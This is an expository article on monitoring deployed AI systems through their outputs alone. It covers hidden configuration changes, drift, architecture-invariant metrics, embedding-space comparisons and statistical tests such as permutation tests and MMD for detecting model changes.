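# Monitoring deployed AI systems through their outputs alone

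## What an outside observer of a deployed AI system can see

Output-based monitoring means checking a deployed AI system by sending it queries and analysing its answers, without looking at its internals. Its main purpose is to find out whether the system has changed. Most firms that build on language models reach them through a provider's API (application programming interface), which accepts queries and returns responses. The provider can change the model, or the software around it, without telling anyone. A regulator, researcher or paying customer can then see little besides the answers.

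The model is only one part of what produces an answer. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and practitioner sources. It distinguishes the model, a function whose parameters come from data, from the larger system of data pipelines, software and infrastructure that makes the model useful. The term "deployed system" covers everything between a query and its answer.

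A few basics first. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. A low value puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high value spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, an unchanged system can give two different answers to the same question. Some APIs also return the logarithm of each token's probability, called the log probability or logprob.

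### One query through a customer-service assistant

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant on a provider's model, and a customer types: "Can I return boots I bought 40 days ago?"

The message may first go to a router, a component that picks which of several models will answer. The shop or the provider may run one to save money. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a product with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models, and smaller "mini" versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. The boots question could therefore go to one model in the morning and another in the afternoon, both under the name GPT-5.

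The next component is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the shop places ahead of the customer's message ("be brief, never promise a refund"). Editing one line can change every answer while the model's name stays the same.

In retrieval-augmented generation, the assistant then searches an index of the shop's documents and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input. A new returns policy, a different way of cutting documents into passages or a new ranking method will change the input, again under the same name. Part of the retrieval can also happen on the provider's side, using an index that doesn't belong to the shop. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announces healthcare configurations that search a dedicated index of medical sources whenever the model uses web search.

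The assembled text now goes through the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A provider can change them by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It can also quantise them, storing each number with fewer bits so that the model runs more cheaply, which slightly changes the probabilities. Whether the model's name changes too depends on the kind of name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each of the company's model IDs stands for one fixed set of weights, and an updated version gets a new ID. Some of its older models also have aliases, short names that point to the most recent dated version. OpenAI offers a name, "chat-latest", that is meant to point to different models over time. The company replaced the model behind it on 7 October and 24 November 2026, and says that it will keep doing so regularly. OpenAI's *chat-latest*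 page lists no dated snapshot, so a customer cannot keep using an earlier version. These are the providers' own accounts, and nobody outside can inspect the weights to confirm them.

In the next step, sampling, the caller can often set the temperature, but the provider decides how the software applies it and what other sampling rules to use. Anthropic lists sampling logic, the request router and the safety classifiers among the things that may change while a model ID and its weights stay fixed.

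Safety classifiers are smaller models that screen queries or answers, and a change to one can be very visible. Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer of these fallbacks in the company's own testing. Someone who asked "Fable 5" the same everyday biology questions before and after the change would probably have received answers from two different models.

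Sometimes the system discloses that it has switched models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's chat application shows a notice and labels the response with the name of the model that wrote it. The switch was harder to see in evaluations of Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the coding tool Claude Code recorded it in a separate log event and left the answer text unmarked, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had written each answer. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the caller had requested a fallback. The British government's AI Security Institute now has its evaluation software record which model served each response.

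The serving software and hardware can also change a system's outputs. Different chips, or different ways of grouping queries for processing, can round numbers differently and so change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Anthropic says that infrastructure updates occasionally produce minor differences, and that they are the most likely cause when a model with a stable ID starts to behave unexpectedly. Serving bugs at the company had larger effects in 2025. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes cost-saving measures that can lower quality without setting off an alert: cutting long inputs short, reusing stored answers and falling back to weaker models. The paper is a taxonomy and does not measure how often this happens.

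Some APIs reveal a little about the backend configuration. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes a `system_fingerprint` field that identifies this configuration, and a seed that callers can fix to make the random draws repeatable. Even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, OpenAI promises only that outputs will "mostly be identical".

So a new public name reliably accompanies only one kind of change, new weights, and only where the provider ties names to fixed versions.

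### The output distribution

The observer can hope to measure the output distribution, $P(y \mid x, s)$, which is the probability that the system will return the complete response $y$ to the query $x$ under the visible settings $s$. Refusals and error messages count as responses. The visible settings are whatever the caller can set or read: the endpoint, the model name, the temperature, and the length limit.

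The hidden parts are still in there, averaged together. Write $c$ for one hidden configuration, such as a particular route, set of retrieved passages and version of the filter. At time $t$,

$$P_t(y \mid x, s) = \sum_c \pi_t(c \mid x, s)\, P_t(y \mid x, s, c)$$

where $\pi_t$ is the share of identical queries that meet configuration $c$. Take a made-up case. The shop's main model gets the boots question right 95% of the time and a cheaper one 75% of the time, and the router sends one query in ten to the cheaper model. The observer sees 93% correct. If the router's share rises to three in ten, the figure drops to 89%. It would also drop to 89% if the routing stayed put and new weights took the main model from 95% to about 90.6%. From the rate of correct answers alone, nobody could tell these apart.

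In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day, and the next day the model's output failed a test for safe encoding. They suggest an unannounced infrastructure change. But they worked by hand through a web interface, with three to five runs per prompt, and with so few runs, random sampling explains the result about as well. They acknowledge that a deployer who sees a change cannot tell whether it came from the weights, the safety policy, the serving system or chance.

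### Three things that people call drift

A shop that tracks how often its assistant is right may see the figure fall for reasons that have little to do with each other. Let $Q_t(x)$ be the share of customers who ask question $x$ at time $t$, and let $R_t(x, y)$ equal 1 if $y$ is a correct answer to $x$ at that time and 0 otherwise. The assistant's accuracy on live traffic is

$$A_t = \sum_x Q_t(x) \sum_y P_t(y \mid x, s)\, R_t(x, y)$$

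Any of the three factors can move.

The assistant's accuracy may fall because customers ask different questions, even if it treats each question exactly as before. In December, for example, many ask about returning gifts, which the assistant handles badly. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift.

An assistant's answer can become wrong without changing, because the world has changed. This is usually called concept drift. For example, if a shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60 and nobody updates the assistant's index, the assistant will go on telling customers that 40 days is too late.

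Or the system may answer the same question differently because $P_t$ itself has changed. Output-based monitoring is meant to detect this kind of drift, which is a lasting change in the output distribution on fixed queries. An observer can look for it by repeatedly sending the same queries (probes), which holds $Q$ constant, and comparing the new responses with stored ones (a baseline). The comparison does not require $R$, because it only tests whether the answers differ. Drift in this sense is not necessarily a fault. If the shop had updated its index on time, the answer to the boots question would rightly have changed, and that change would count as drift.

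### Earlier work on machine-learning APIs

Researchers were measuring this kind of change before language models became common products. For *Losing Confidence in Quality* (2019), Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues sent the same photographs to three commercial image-recognition services over 11 months. One service changed its top label for 16.19% of the images in a set of 1,650, and for 5.85% in a public set of 5,000. The researchers asked providers to let customers pin a version by date and to include an identifier in each response. Dated model names and OpenAI's fingerprint field later provided roughly these features.

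In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) studied the problem systematically. They tested commercial services for speech recognition, sentiment analysis and facial emotion recognition on 12 standard datasets in spring 2020 and again in spring 2021, which gave 36 service-dataset pairs. Accuracy changed by more than 1% in 12 of these pairs, sometimes for the worse. The datasets stayed the same, so changed inputs could not explain the difference. The accuracy of IBM's speech service fell by 7% on a set of spoken digits, partly because the newer version more often mistook "four" for "five".

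Overall accuracy doesn't show that detail, so they measured the change in the confusion matrix, a table $C$ whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that an item has true label $i$ and the service returns label $j$. The shift is $\Delta C = C - C^{o}$, where $C^{o}$ is the older table. The sum of its diagonal is the change in accuracy, and the other entries show which mistakes became more or less common.

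Each query costs a fee, and filling in such a table by random sampling takes many of them. The paper's algorithm, MASA, spends the budget unevenly. It sorts the labelled data into groups by true label $i$ and difficulty $k$, and gives each group an uncertainty score

$$\sigma_{i,k}^2 = 1 - \sum_j \Pr[\hat{y} = j \mid \text{group } i,k]^2$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the label that the service returns. If the service always gives one label for a group, the score is 0 and a couple of queries are enough. If it splits evenly between two labels, the score is 0.5. With $N$ queries to spend, the best allocation gives each group a number proportional to $p_{i,k}\,\sigma_{i,k}$, where $p_{i,k}$ is the group's share of the data. Nobody knows the scores in advance, so MASA queries every group twice, makes rough estimates, and then keeps choosing the group where one more answer should help most, with an allowance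 for groups it has barely sampled. For equal error it needed less than half the queries of uniform sampling in many cases, and in some only a tenth.

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, collected 1,761,417 predictions between 2020 and 2022 and found shifts in more than 60% of 63 pairs. It also showed that a stable score can hide many changes in individual predictions. IBM's accuracy on one digit dataset rose by 4% from 2020 to 2021, yet 20.6% of its predictions changed. The update had evidently fixed some errors and introduced others.

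These methods need a short list of possible labels and a known right answer for every item. A free-text reply about boots has neither, and three of the same researchers faced this problem when they studied ChatGPT in 2023.

### Who has which access

How much an observer can learn depends on their access to the system. An observer with black-box access can send queries and read the text that comes back. One with white-box access can also inspect the weights and internal computations. Papers differ on what counts as grey-box access, the level in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for limited views of the internals, including log probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and retrieval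 store of a firm that deploys another company's model. For measurement through an API, it is useful to define grey-box access narrowly, as access to output text plus token log probabilities.

The provider has white-box access to its own model. An outside auditor usually has only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that anything deeper remains at the developer's discretion. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that is. Log probabilities would reduce the variance of evaluators' measurements, but these probabilities can also reveal details of a model's architecture, which gives a provider a reason to withhold them. For an auditor who uses only the commercial product, rate limits can also leave too few answers for a statistically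 significant result.

A business that deploys a provider's model can see only part of the system. Our shop can read its own system prompt and save the passages that its index returned for the boots question, but, like the auditor, it cannot see the provider's weights or filters. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical case with the same structure, in which a financial firm's assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can check its retrieval store for a corrupted entry and replay queries against the parts it controls. The provider can look for poisoned fine-tuning data. The regulator sees only the harmful answers, so it must infer their cause with much less confidence. It may also be unable to reproduce them, because an unannounced update may have replaced the system that gave them.

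Better access has not by itself led to well-tested monitoring. The review by Naveed and colleagues includes 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 include no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate the approach or tool in live production.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, in part because a black-box audit doesn't depend on a system's inner workings. If a shop switched its AI system's provider, discarded the index and rewrote the prompt overnight, an auditor could still ask the same questions about boots and compare the new answers with the old ones.

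## What makes a metric independent of architecture

An auditor who repeats the boots questions after such an overhaul relies on a property called architecture invariance. Take two deployed systems, $S$ and $S'$, and a metric $M$ that assigns a value to each. The metric is invariant if

$$P_S(y \mid x, s) = P_{S'}(y \mid x, s)\ \text{ for every response } y \text{ and permitted query } x \;\Longrightarrow\; M(S) = M(S')$$

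Permitted queries are the ones the observer is able and allowed to send. A whole conversation can count as one query. $M(S)$ is the value that unlimited sampling would give. Estimates from a limited number of answers differ a little even between identical systems, so in practice invariance means that the estimates follow the same distribution.

The definition depends on what counts as a response. An observer with grey-box access receives log probabilities along with the text, and these may differ between two systems that return the same texts equally often. The point in the system where the observer collects responses also matters. *Benchmarking Terminology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work-in-progress draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that an output filter can hide a fault from anyone who looks only at filtered responses, and therefore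 forbids comparing results from different observation points. Its terminology also includes the idea of invariance, defining two faults as equivalent if they shift a measured indicator equally, whatever caused them.

### Three demands on a metric

People who call a metric "architecture-independent" may have any of three demands in mind, each stricter than the one before.

The weakest requirement for architecture independence is that the metric uses only outputs, which restates the formal definition. This also means the observer can't choose questions based on the system's architecture. Suppose an auditor writes questions from an assistant's document index when it has one, and takes them from a general list when it doesn't. Two assistants that behave identically could then get different scores.

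A stricter requirement is to use the same probes, settings and processing for every system. Some methods that use only outputs don't meet it. For example, methods that rely on border inputs, which are prompts on which a particular model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, require an observer to search for new prompts for each model.

The strictest requirement is that a given value or alarm threshold means the same thing for every system. If a score of 0.2 reflects a trivial rewording in one assistant and wrong refund advice in another, the metric does not meet this requirement, even though the same program computed both scores.

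| Metric | Outputs only | Common procedure | Common meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure rate | Yes, if the grader sees only responses | Yes, with one question set and one grading rule | Mostly, for the same mix of questions |
| Disagreement rate between versions | Yes, if the response reveals the outcome | Yes | Only after a correction for randomness |
| Distance between embedded responses | Yes | Yes, with one embedding model | No |
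| Token log probabilities | Only if they count as output | Only where APIs return them and tokenisers match | No |
| Internal activations | No | No | No |

The task failure rate comes closest to meeting all three. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes judging a deployment by its whole policy for handling requests. For each class of failure, such as a factual error or an unauthorised action, it defines the probability that a request ends in that failure, given the whole system and its setting. The definition does not refer to the model, so on the same requests a 10% rate means one failure in ten for any design. Grading can still distort the comparison, for instance if the program that checks answers accepts "14 days" but rejects "two weeks".

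To compare systems of different designs, a score has to ignore how each one reached its answer. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) object in *Machine Psychometrics* that a correct answer may come from reasoning, memorised text or a search with tools, and that a single accuracy score doesn't show which. This is a fair objection if the aim is to predict how a model will behave under pressure.

The disagreement rate measures change between consecutive versions of a system. Abbas and colleagues define it as the chance that the old and new versions handle a request $x$, picked at random from the usual mix, in different ways:

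$$\Pr[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

$g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses: answer, abstain, escalate to a person, or authorise an action. The operator estimates the rate on a fixed set of test requests. A rate above zero may mean that the new version is choosing better, so the operator inspects the requests whose outcome type changed before treating the change as a failure. The rate doesn't measure changes in content within one outcome type. If our shop's assistant said "30 days" last week and says "14 days" today, both count as "answer" and the rate stays at zero. An outside observer may also be unable to see some outcomes, such as an action that the system authorises without mentioning it.

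The formula treats each version as giving one fixed outcome per request, and real systems are random. Suppose an unchanged assistant escalates every request with probability 0.1. Two runs will then disagree with probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. A perfectly repeatable assistant gets the same 0.18 if an update changes its outcome on 18% of requests. So one value can mean either no change or a large one. The remedy is to measure how often each version disagrees with itself, and subtract the average of those two rates. For a single request this leaves

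$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_o \big(p_t(o) - p_{t+1}(o)\big)^2$$

where $p_t(o)$ is the probability that version $t$ chooses outcome $o$. The result is zero exactly when the two versions choose every outcome equally often. The energy distance, a standard statistic for comparing samples, applies the same subtraction to distances between free-text answers.

To measure such distances, an observer usually runs each response through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The observer chooses this model and can use the same one for every system, so the distances are computed from the systems' outputs alone and by a common procedure.

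Log probabilities depend on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models both answer "14 days" with probability 0.9 and "30 days" with probability 0.1. One has a single token for "14", so its answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 1, and the average log probability per token is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.9 \approx -0.053$. The other cuts "14" into two digits, so its answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 1 and 1, and the average is about $-0.035$ for the same text. Adding the log probabilities instead of averaging them solves this problem, because the sum is $\ln 0.9$ in both cases, but it doesn't help with an API that returns no log probabilities.

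Internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, can't serve as an architecture-independent metric. An engineer can reorder the units in a layer and reconnect them to match. This changes the list of activations but leaves every output the same. Two models with different numbers of layers don't have matching lists to compare.

### When equal numbers mean different things

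Most output-based metrics in use do not mean quite the same thing for every system. One obvious reason is response length. Suppose a monitor measures the share of words that differ between an old reply and a new one. If a terse assistant changes "14 days" to "30 days", half its words have changed. If a chatty assistant makes the same change in a 150-word reply, the share is under 1%, even though customers get the same wrong information. Length can affect distances between embeddings in a similar way, because each embedding summarises the whole reply. Long replies also tend to vary more in wording from run to run, which makes a real change harder to detect.

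Many current models write hidden reasoning, which the API does not return, before the visible answer. Some APIs count this reasoning towards the length limit, so the same limit can leave one system room for a full answer and cut another off mid-sentence. Hidden reasoning also changes what a log probability means. If the reasoning arrives at 14 days, the visible token "14" may have a probability close to 1, even if another run would have arrived at 30.

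Assistants differ in how they word refusals as well as in how often they refuse. One may use a fixed sentence while another writes a new explanation each time. If a provider rewords the fixed sentence, the embedding of every refusal changes, even though the assistant still refuses the same requests. A monitor that counts the old sentence would find no refusals. Abbas and colleagues list other kinds of non-answer, including a request for missing information, a referral to a person and a blocked action. An observer has to decide which of these count as refusals before comparing two systems.

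The embedding model sets the scale of every distance. A model that groups texts mainly by topic may place "14 days" and "30 days" close together because both are return periods, so the distance barely reflects the difference that matters most to the customer. There is some evidence that the choice of model matters less for ranking changes by size. Bridgeford and Helm (2025), in *Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems*, repeated an analysis with four embedding models and found rank correlations above 0.99. But that was a single application, and an observer still can't carry a threshold of 0.2 from one embedding model to another, even if both rank the changes in the same order.

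Calibration is a partial remedy. The observer first measures how much each system varies when nothing has changed, then judges new differences against that baseline. Gaikwad wants every fault size reported with this baseline variability. If each system's alarm threshold is set so that 5% of comparisons trigger it when the system is unchanged, the false-alarm rate is the same for every system. The alarm can still miss a much larger change in a variable system than in a stable one.

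### Two assistants that no answer can tell apart

Suppose customers ask, "How long do I have to return boots?" One assistant is a fine-tuned model with no retrieval, and its weights give "14 days" a probability of 0.9 and "30 days" a probability of 0.1. The other uses retrieval and repeats whatever period appears on the page it receives. Nine searches in ten return the current page, which gives 14 days, and one in ten returns an outdated page, which gives 30. Assume that the two assistants also match on every other permitted query. Then

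$$P_{\text{fine-tuned}}(\text{14 days}) = 0.9, \qquad P_{\text{retrieval}}(\text{14 days}) = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$$

An invariant metric must give the retrieval assistant and the fine-tuned assistant the same value. If $k$ of $n$ independent answers are "14 days", the probability of that exact sequence is $0.9^k \times 0.1^{\,n-k}$ under either design. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1 for every $n$, so collecting more answers provides no evidence about the design. Any rule for guessing the design from the text will label both assistants "retrieval" equally often, so a rule that correctly identifies the retrieval assistant 80% of the time will also misidentify the fine-tuned one 80% of the time.

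The same argument applies to measuring change. Suppose both assistants answered "14 days" every time last week. Then further fine-tuning altered one, and somebody added the outdated page to the other's index. The two output distributions match both before and after these changes, so any invariant measure of change gives the same value for both assistants. Such a measure makes the two designs comparable by ignoring the differences between them, so an observer can use it to establish that the answers changed and by how much, but not which component changed.

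More access would help here. Whenever the fine-tuned model outputs "14 days", its log probabilities add up to $\ln 0.9 \approx -0.105$. The retrieval assistant's add up to about zero in every run, because the retrieved page already determines the answer. An operator could also look up which page the search returned. Naveed and colleagues conclude that monitoring only the endpoint gives an incomplete account of a system's health. Operators of a retrieval system cannot tell whether the retrieved passages or the generated text caused a poor answer unless they score the two separately.

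An observer who sees only text has to assume which probes depend on which components. For example, the answer to the boots question may depend on the index, while the answer to "What is 17 × 23?" does not. If both answers change, then under this assumption a change to the index cannot be the whole explanation. The assumption has to come from another source, such as knowledge of how the system works or experiments that change one component at a time. If it is wrong, the attribution may be wrong, however many answers the observer collects.

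### A shared space for systems of any design

The data kernel perspective space is a well-developed attempt to compare systems through their answers alone. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, start with $n$ systems and put the same $m$ queries to each of them, $r$ times per query. An embedding model turns every response into a vector. For each system $i$, they average the $r$ vectors for each query and stack the averages as the rows of a table $\bar{X}_i$. The distance between two systems is

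$$D_{ii'} = \frac{1}{m}\,\lVert \bar{X}_i - \bar{X}_{i'} \rVert_F$$

where the double bars mean: subtract one table from the other, square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. A technique called multidimensional scaling then finds a point for each system, in a space of only a few dimensions, so that the distances between points match $D$ as closely as possible.

Suppose the boots question is the only query and the embeddings of "14 days" and "30 days" are one unit apart. Our two assistants' average embeddings both lie one tenth of the way from "14 days" to "30 days", so the same point represents both assistants. An assistant that always answers "14 days" is 0.1 away from that point, and one that always answers "30 days" is 0.9 away.

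The method uses only outputs and applies the same procedure to every system, and distances within one space share a scale. Distances are not comparable between spaces built with different queries or embedding models, and the coordinates have no fixed orientation. Averaging the responses also loses information. An assistant that always replied "14 days, or 30 for some members" might land on the same point as our two, even though it never contradicts itself. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only differences in average response. They suggest measuring the distance between whole distributions instead, which would probably take more computation.

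Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space*, prove that enough repeats bring the estimated distances between points as close as one likes to the true ones, meaning those that the full response distributions would give. All systems must answer the same queries, their responses must go through the same embedding model, and the repeats must be independent. If the number of queries grows as well, the true distances must settle towards fixed values, and it is enough that for every system $i$

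$$\frac{1}{r}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma_{ij} \to 0$$

where $\gamma_{ij}$ measures how much the system's embedded responses to query $j$ vary. In words, the number of repeats has to outgrow the average variability of the responses.

That result holds in the limit, but an auditor can collect only a finite number of answers. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (Acharyya, Agterberg and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in this finite case. The bound grows with $n/\sqrt{mr}$ for $n$ systems, $m$ queries and $r$ repeats of each query, so if $m$ is fixed, $r$ must grow faster than $n^2$ to guarantee that the error vanishes. The bound also gives a test for whether two systems differ. If every estimated point is within $\kappa$ of its true position, two systems whose estimated points are more than $2\kappa$ apart must have different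 true positions.

In simulations with 25 systems and two queries, the average error was 0.149 and the bound was 0.376. The simulations used about 1,400 responses per query from each system, or about 70,000 in all. The bound contains constants that the researchers set by hand for these checks, and it assumes that the true positions fit in a fixed number of dimensions. The bound is more useful for estimating how quickly the error shrinks than for deciding how many queries an auditor should run.

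Rougher positions have been good enough for prediction. Helm and colleagues used a single response per query in all their experiments. In one, they made 550 systems from one Llama 2 model by putting a different sentence about the statistician R. A. Fisher before each system's queries. Half the sentences concerned his statistics and half his support for eugenics. The answers to 100 questions about Fisher separated the two groups, and a system's position helped predict how often it would say yes to a further question, whether Fisher was great. Comparing weights would have revealed no differences, because all 550 systems had the same weights. In another experiment they used 58 models, many of them fine-tuned or merged from others in the set. Given enough queries, a model's nearest neighbour in the space predicted its toxicity and bias scores better than the models it was related to by fine-tuning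 or merging.

Later work uses the space to reduce testing. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) predicts a model's benchmark score from its answers to a few of the questions and the stored answers of other models. Needing answers to the same questions is a serious restriction in this setting. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) proves that if the models have answered entirely different questions, the ordinary method can do no better than predict the average score. It proposes a variant that also compares answers to different questions, taking into account how similar the questions are.

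To follow change over time, Bridgeford and Helm give each system a separate point for each date, so that drift appears as movement. They built 99 simulated members of the US Congress, each consisting of the same Ministral 8B model with retrieval from one politician's tweets. They questioned these systems as of 14 dates between 2018 and 2024, limiting retrieval to the tweets available at each date. On public health questions, the largest movements clustered around the first two years of the Covid-19 pandemic (rank correlation 0.51, $p = 0.014$). Control questions about candy and chocolate showed no such pattern (0.01, $p = 0.956$). The test for movement in a single system is somewhat too sensitive, flagging 5–10% of unchanged systems in simulations when the target was 5%. The researchers accepted this excess on the real data because avoiding it would have taken about four times as much computation.

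They also state that the method detects a change in behaviour without showing whether the model, the retrieval, the tools or the environment caused it. In this study they could narrow down the cause because they had kept the model fixed. The systems' answers to the candy questions also changed over time, though less distinctively, and each system fetched two tweets for every question. An outsider who assumed that retrieval could not affect answers about chocolate would have wrongly blamed the model.

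Control questions can mislead about fine-tuning as well. Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 versions of Llama 2, half of them partly on questions and answers about politics, and tried to identify that half from their responses. A simple classifier beat chance even with control questions, on topics absent from all the training data, as long as there were enough of them. Fifty control questions worked about as well as 10 about politics.

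## Comparing two sets of responses statistically

Two batches of answers from the same unchanged system will usually differ a little, because the software picks tokens at random. A two-sample test helps an observer decide whether the difference is bigger than this randomness would normally produce. Let $P$ be the output distribution behind the stored baseline and $Q$ the one behind the new responses. The test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed:

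$$H_0:\ P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x)\ \text{ for every probe } x$$

The observer cannot see $P$ or $Q$, only samples from each. The observer uses the samples to compute a statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the two distributions differ more. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if $P = Q$. If the p-value is below a limit chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the observer reports a change. With a limit of 0.05, about one in 20 tests of an unchanged system gives a false alarm.

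A test's power is the probability that it detects a real change. It depends on the size of the change, the number of responses and the choice of statistic. A p-value above the limit doesn't show that the system is unchanged, since the test may have had too little power to detect a change.

### A permutation test on eight answers

Suppose an auditor asked our shop's assistant the boots question four times last week and got "14 days" every time. This week the auditor asks four more times and gets "14 days" once and "30 days" three times.

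A natural statistic compares how often answers match within a week with how often they match across the two weeks:

$$T = m_{\text{last}} + m_{\text{this}} - 2\,m_{\text{across}}$$

where each $m$ is the share of pairs that match. All six pairs from last week match, so $m_{\text{last}} = 1$. Three of this week's six pairs match, so $m_{\text{this}} = 0.5$. Of the 16 pairs with one answer from each week, four match, so $m_{\text{across}} = 0.25$. This gives $T = 1 + 0.5 - 0.5 = 1$.

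If nothing has changed, any four of the eight answers were as likely as any other four to be last week's. So to judge whether 1 is large, the auditor pools the answers (five "14 days" and three "30 days") and computes $T$ for each of the 70 ways to split them into two groups of four.

| "30 days" answers in the first group | Number of splits | $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 30 | −0.17 |
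| 2 | 30 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.00 |

Ten of the 70 splits give a value at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 10/70, or about 0.14. This is above the 0.05 limit, so the auditor can't report a change, even though three of the four new answers are different. If all four had been "30 days", the p-value would have been 2/70, or about 0.03. An auditor who runs one prompt three times before an update and three times after it can never reach the 0.05 limit with this test, because even a complete change gives 2/20, or 0.10.

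Hundreds of answers can be split in too many ways to list, so software tries perhaps 1,000 random splits and reports the share that give a value at least as large as the observed one. The procedure needs no theory of how language models vary, but it assumes that an unchanged system's answers are interchangeable. This assumption may fail if one batch was collected on a quiet night and the other on a busy afternoon.

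### Matching answers token by token

The statistic in the boots example is a simple case of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are independent responses from $P$, $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are independent responses from $Q$, and the kernel $k$ scores how similar two responses are. The boots example used a kernel that equals 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. That kernel is nearly useless for long answers, because two 50-token answers hardly ever match exactly even if they come from the same model.

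Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead count the positions at which two responses to the same prompt have the same token:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y_i'\}$$

$L$ is the maximum length, and the software pads shorter answers. This is the Hamming kernel, named after the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two strings differ. On one set of multilingual prompts, the Hamming test detected 4-bit quantisation 93% of the time. The exact-match test detected it 5% of the time, no better than its permitted false alarm rate.

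Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking a model to continue a 100-character extract from Wikipedia. They drew an average of 10 continuations per prompt from each side, up to 50 tokens long, and compared full-precision models with altered versions. Some alterations were quantised weights, and one was a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text later. Median power across the alterations was 77.4%, but it varied a great deal by model:

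| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test had very little power to tell 16-bit from 32-bit weights. More samples can raise the power in some of the weaker cases. When the test compared characters instead of tokens, which is harder, going from 10 to 50 answers per prompt raised its power to detect 8-bit Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%.

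Larger changes were easier to find. The test detected nearly every change of temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, and every swap between models except some within the Llama family. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples. This held even when the examples were code and the probes were Wikipedia extracts, so an observer may not need probes on the fine-tuning topic.

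The MMD with a Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss changes in how tokens are combined. Suppose an assistant answers "Yes, free" half the time and "No, paid" the other half, and after an update it answers "Yes, paid" and "No, free" equally often. Each word is as common at its position as before, so the MMD is zero, even though the old version never gave either of the new answers. The kernel can also make two nearly identical texts look unrelated, because one missing space at the start of a reply shifts every later character.

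In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine providers, that claimed to serve four of Meta's Llama models. They took reference responses from the weights that Meta had published, and failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. Eleven endpoints failed. An audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar even at the most expensive endpoint. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.)

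An endpoint that fails the statistical test doesn't necessarily give worse answers. Fireworks AI's Llama-3.1 8B endpoint failed the test on a set of programming problems, yet 68% of its solutions were correct, compared with 67% for Meta's full-precision weights. Perplexity's endpoint for the same model also failed the test, and only 6% of its solutions were correct.

### Distances between embedded answers

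Another way to handle free text is to embed each response as a vector and compare the two clouds of vectors. The energy distance does this with

$$E(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X - X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y - Y'\rVert$$

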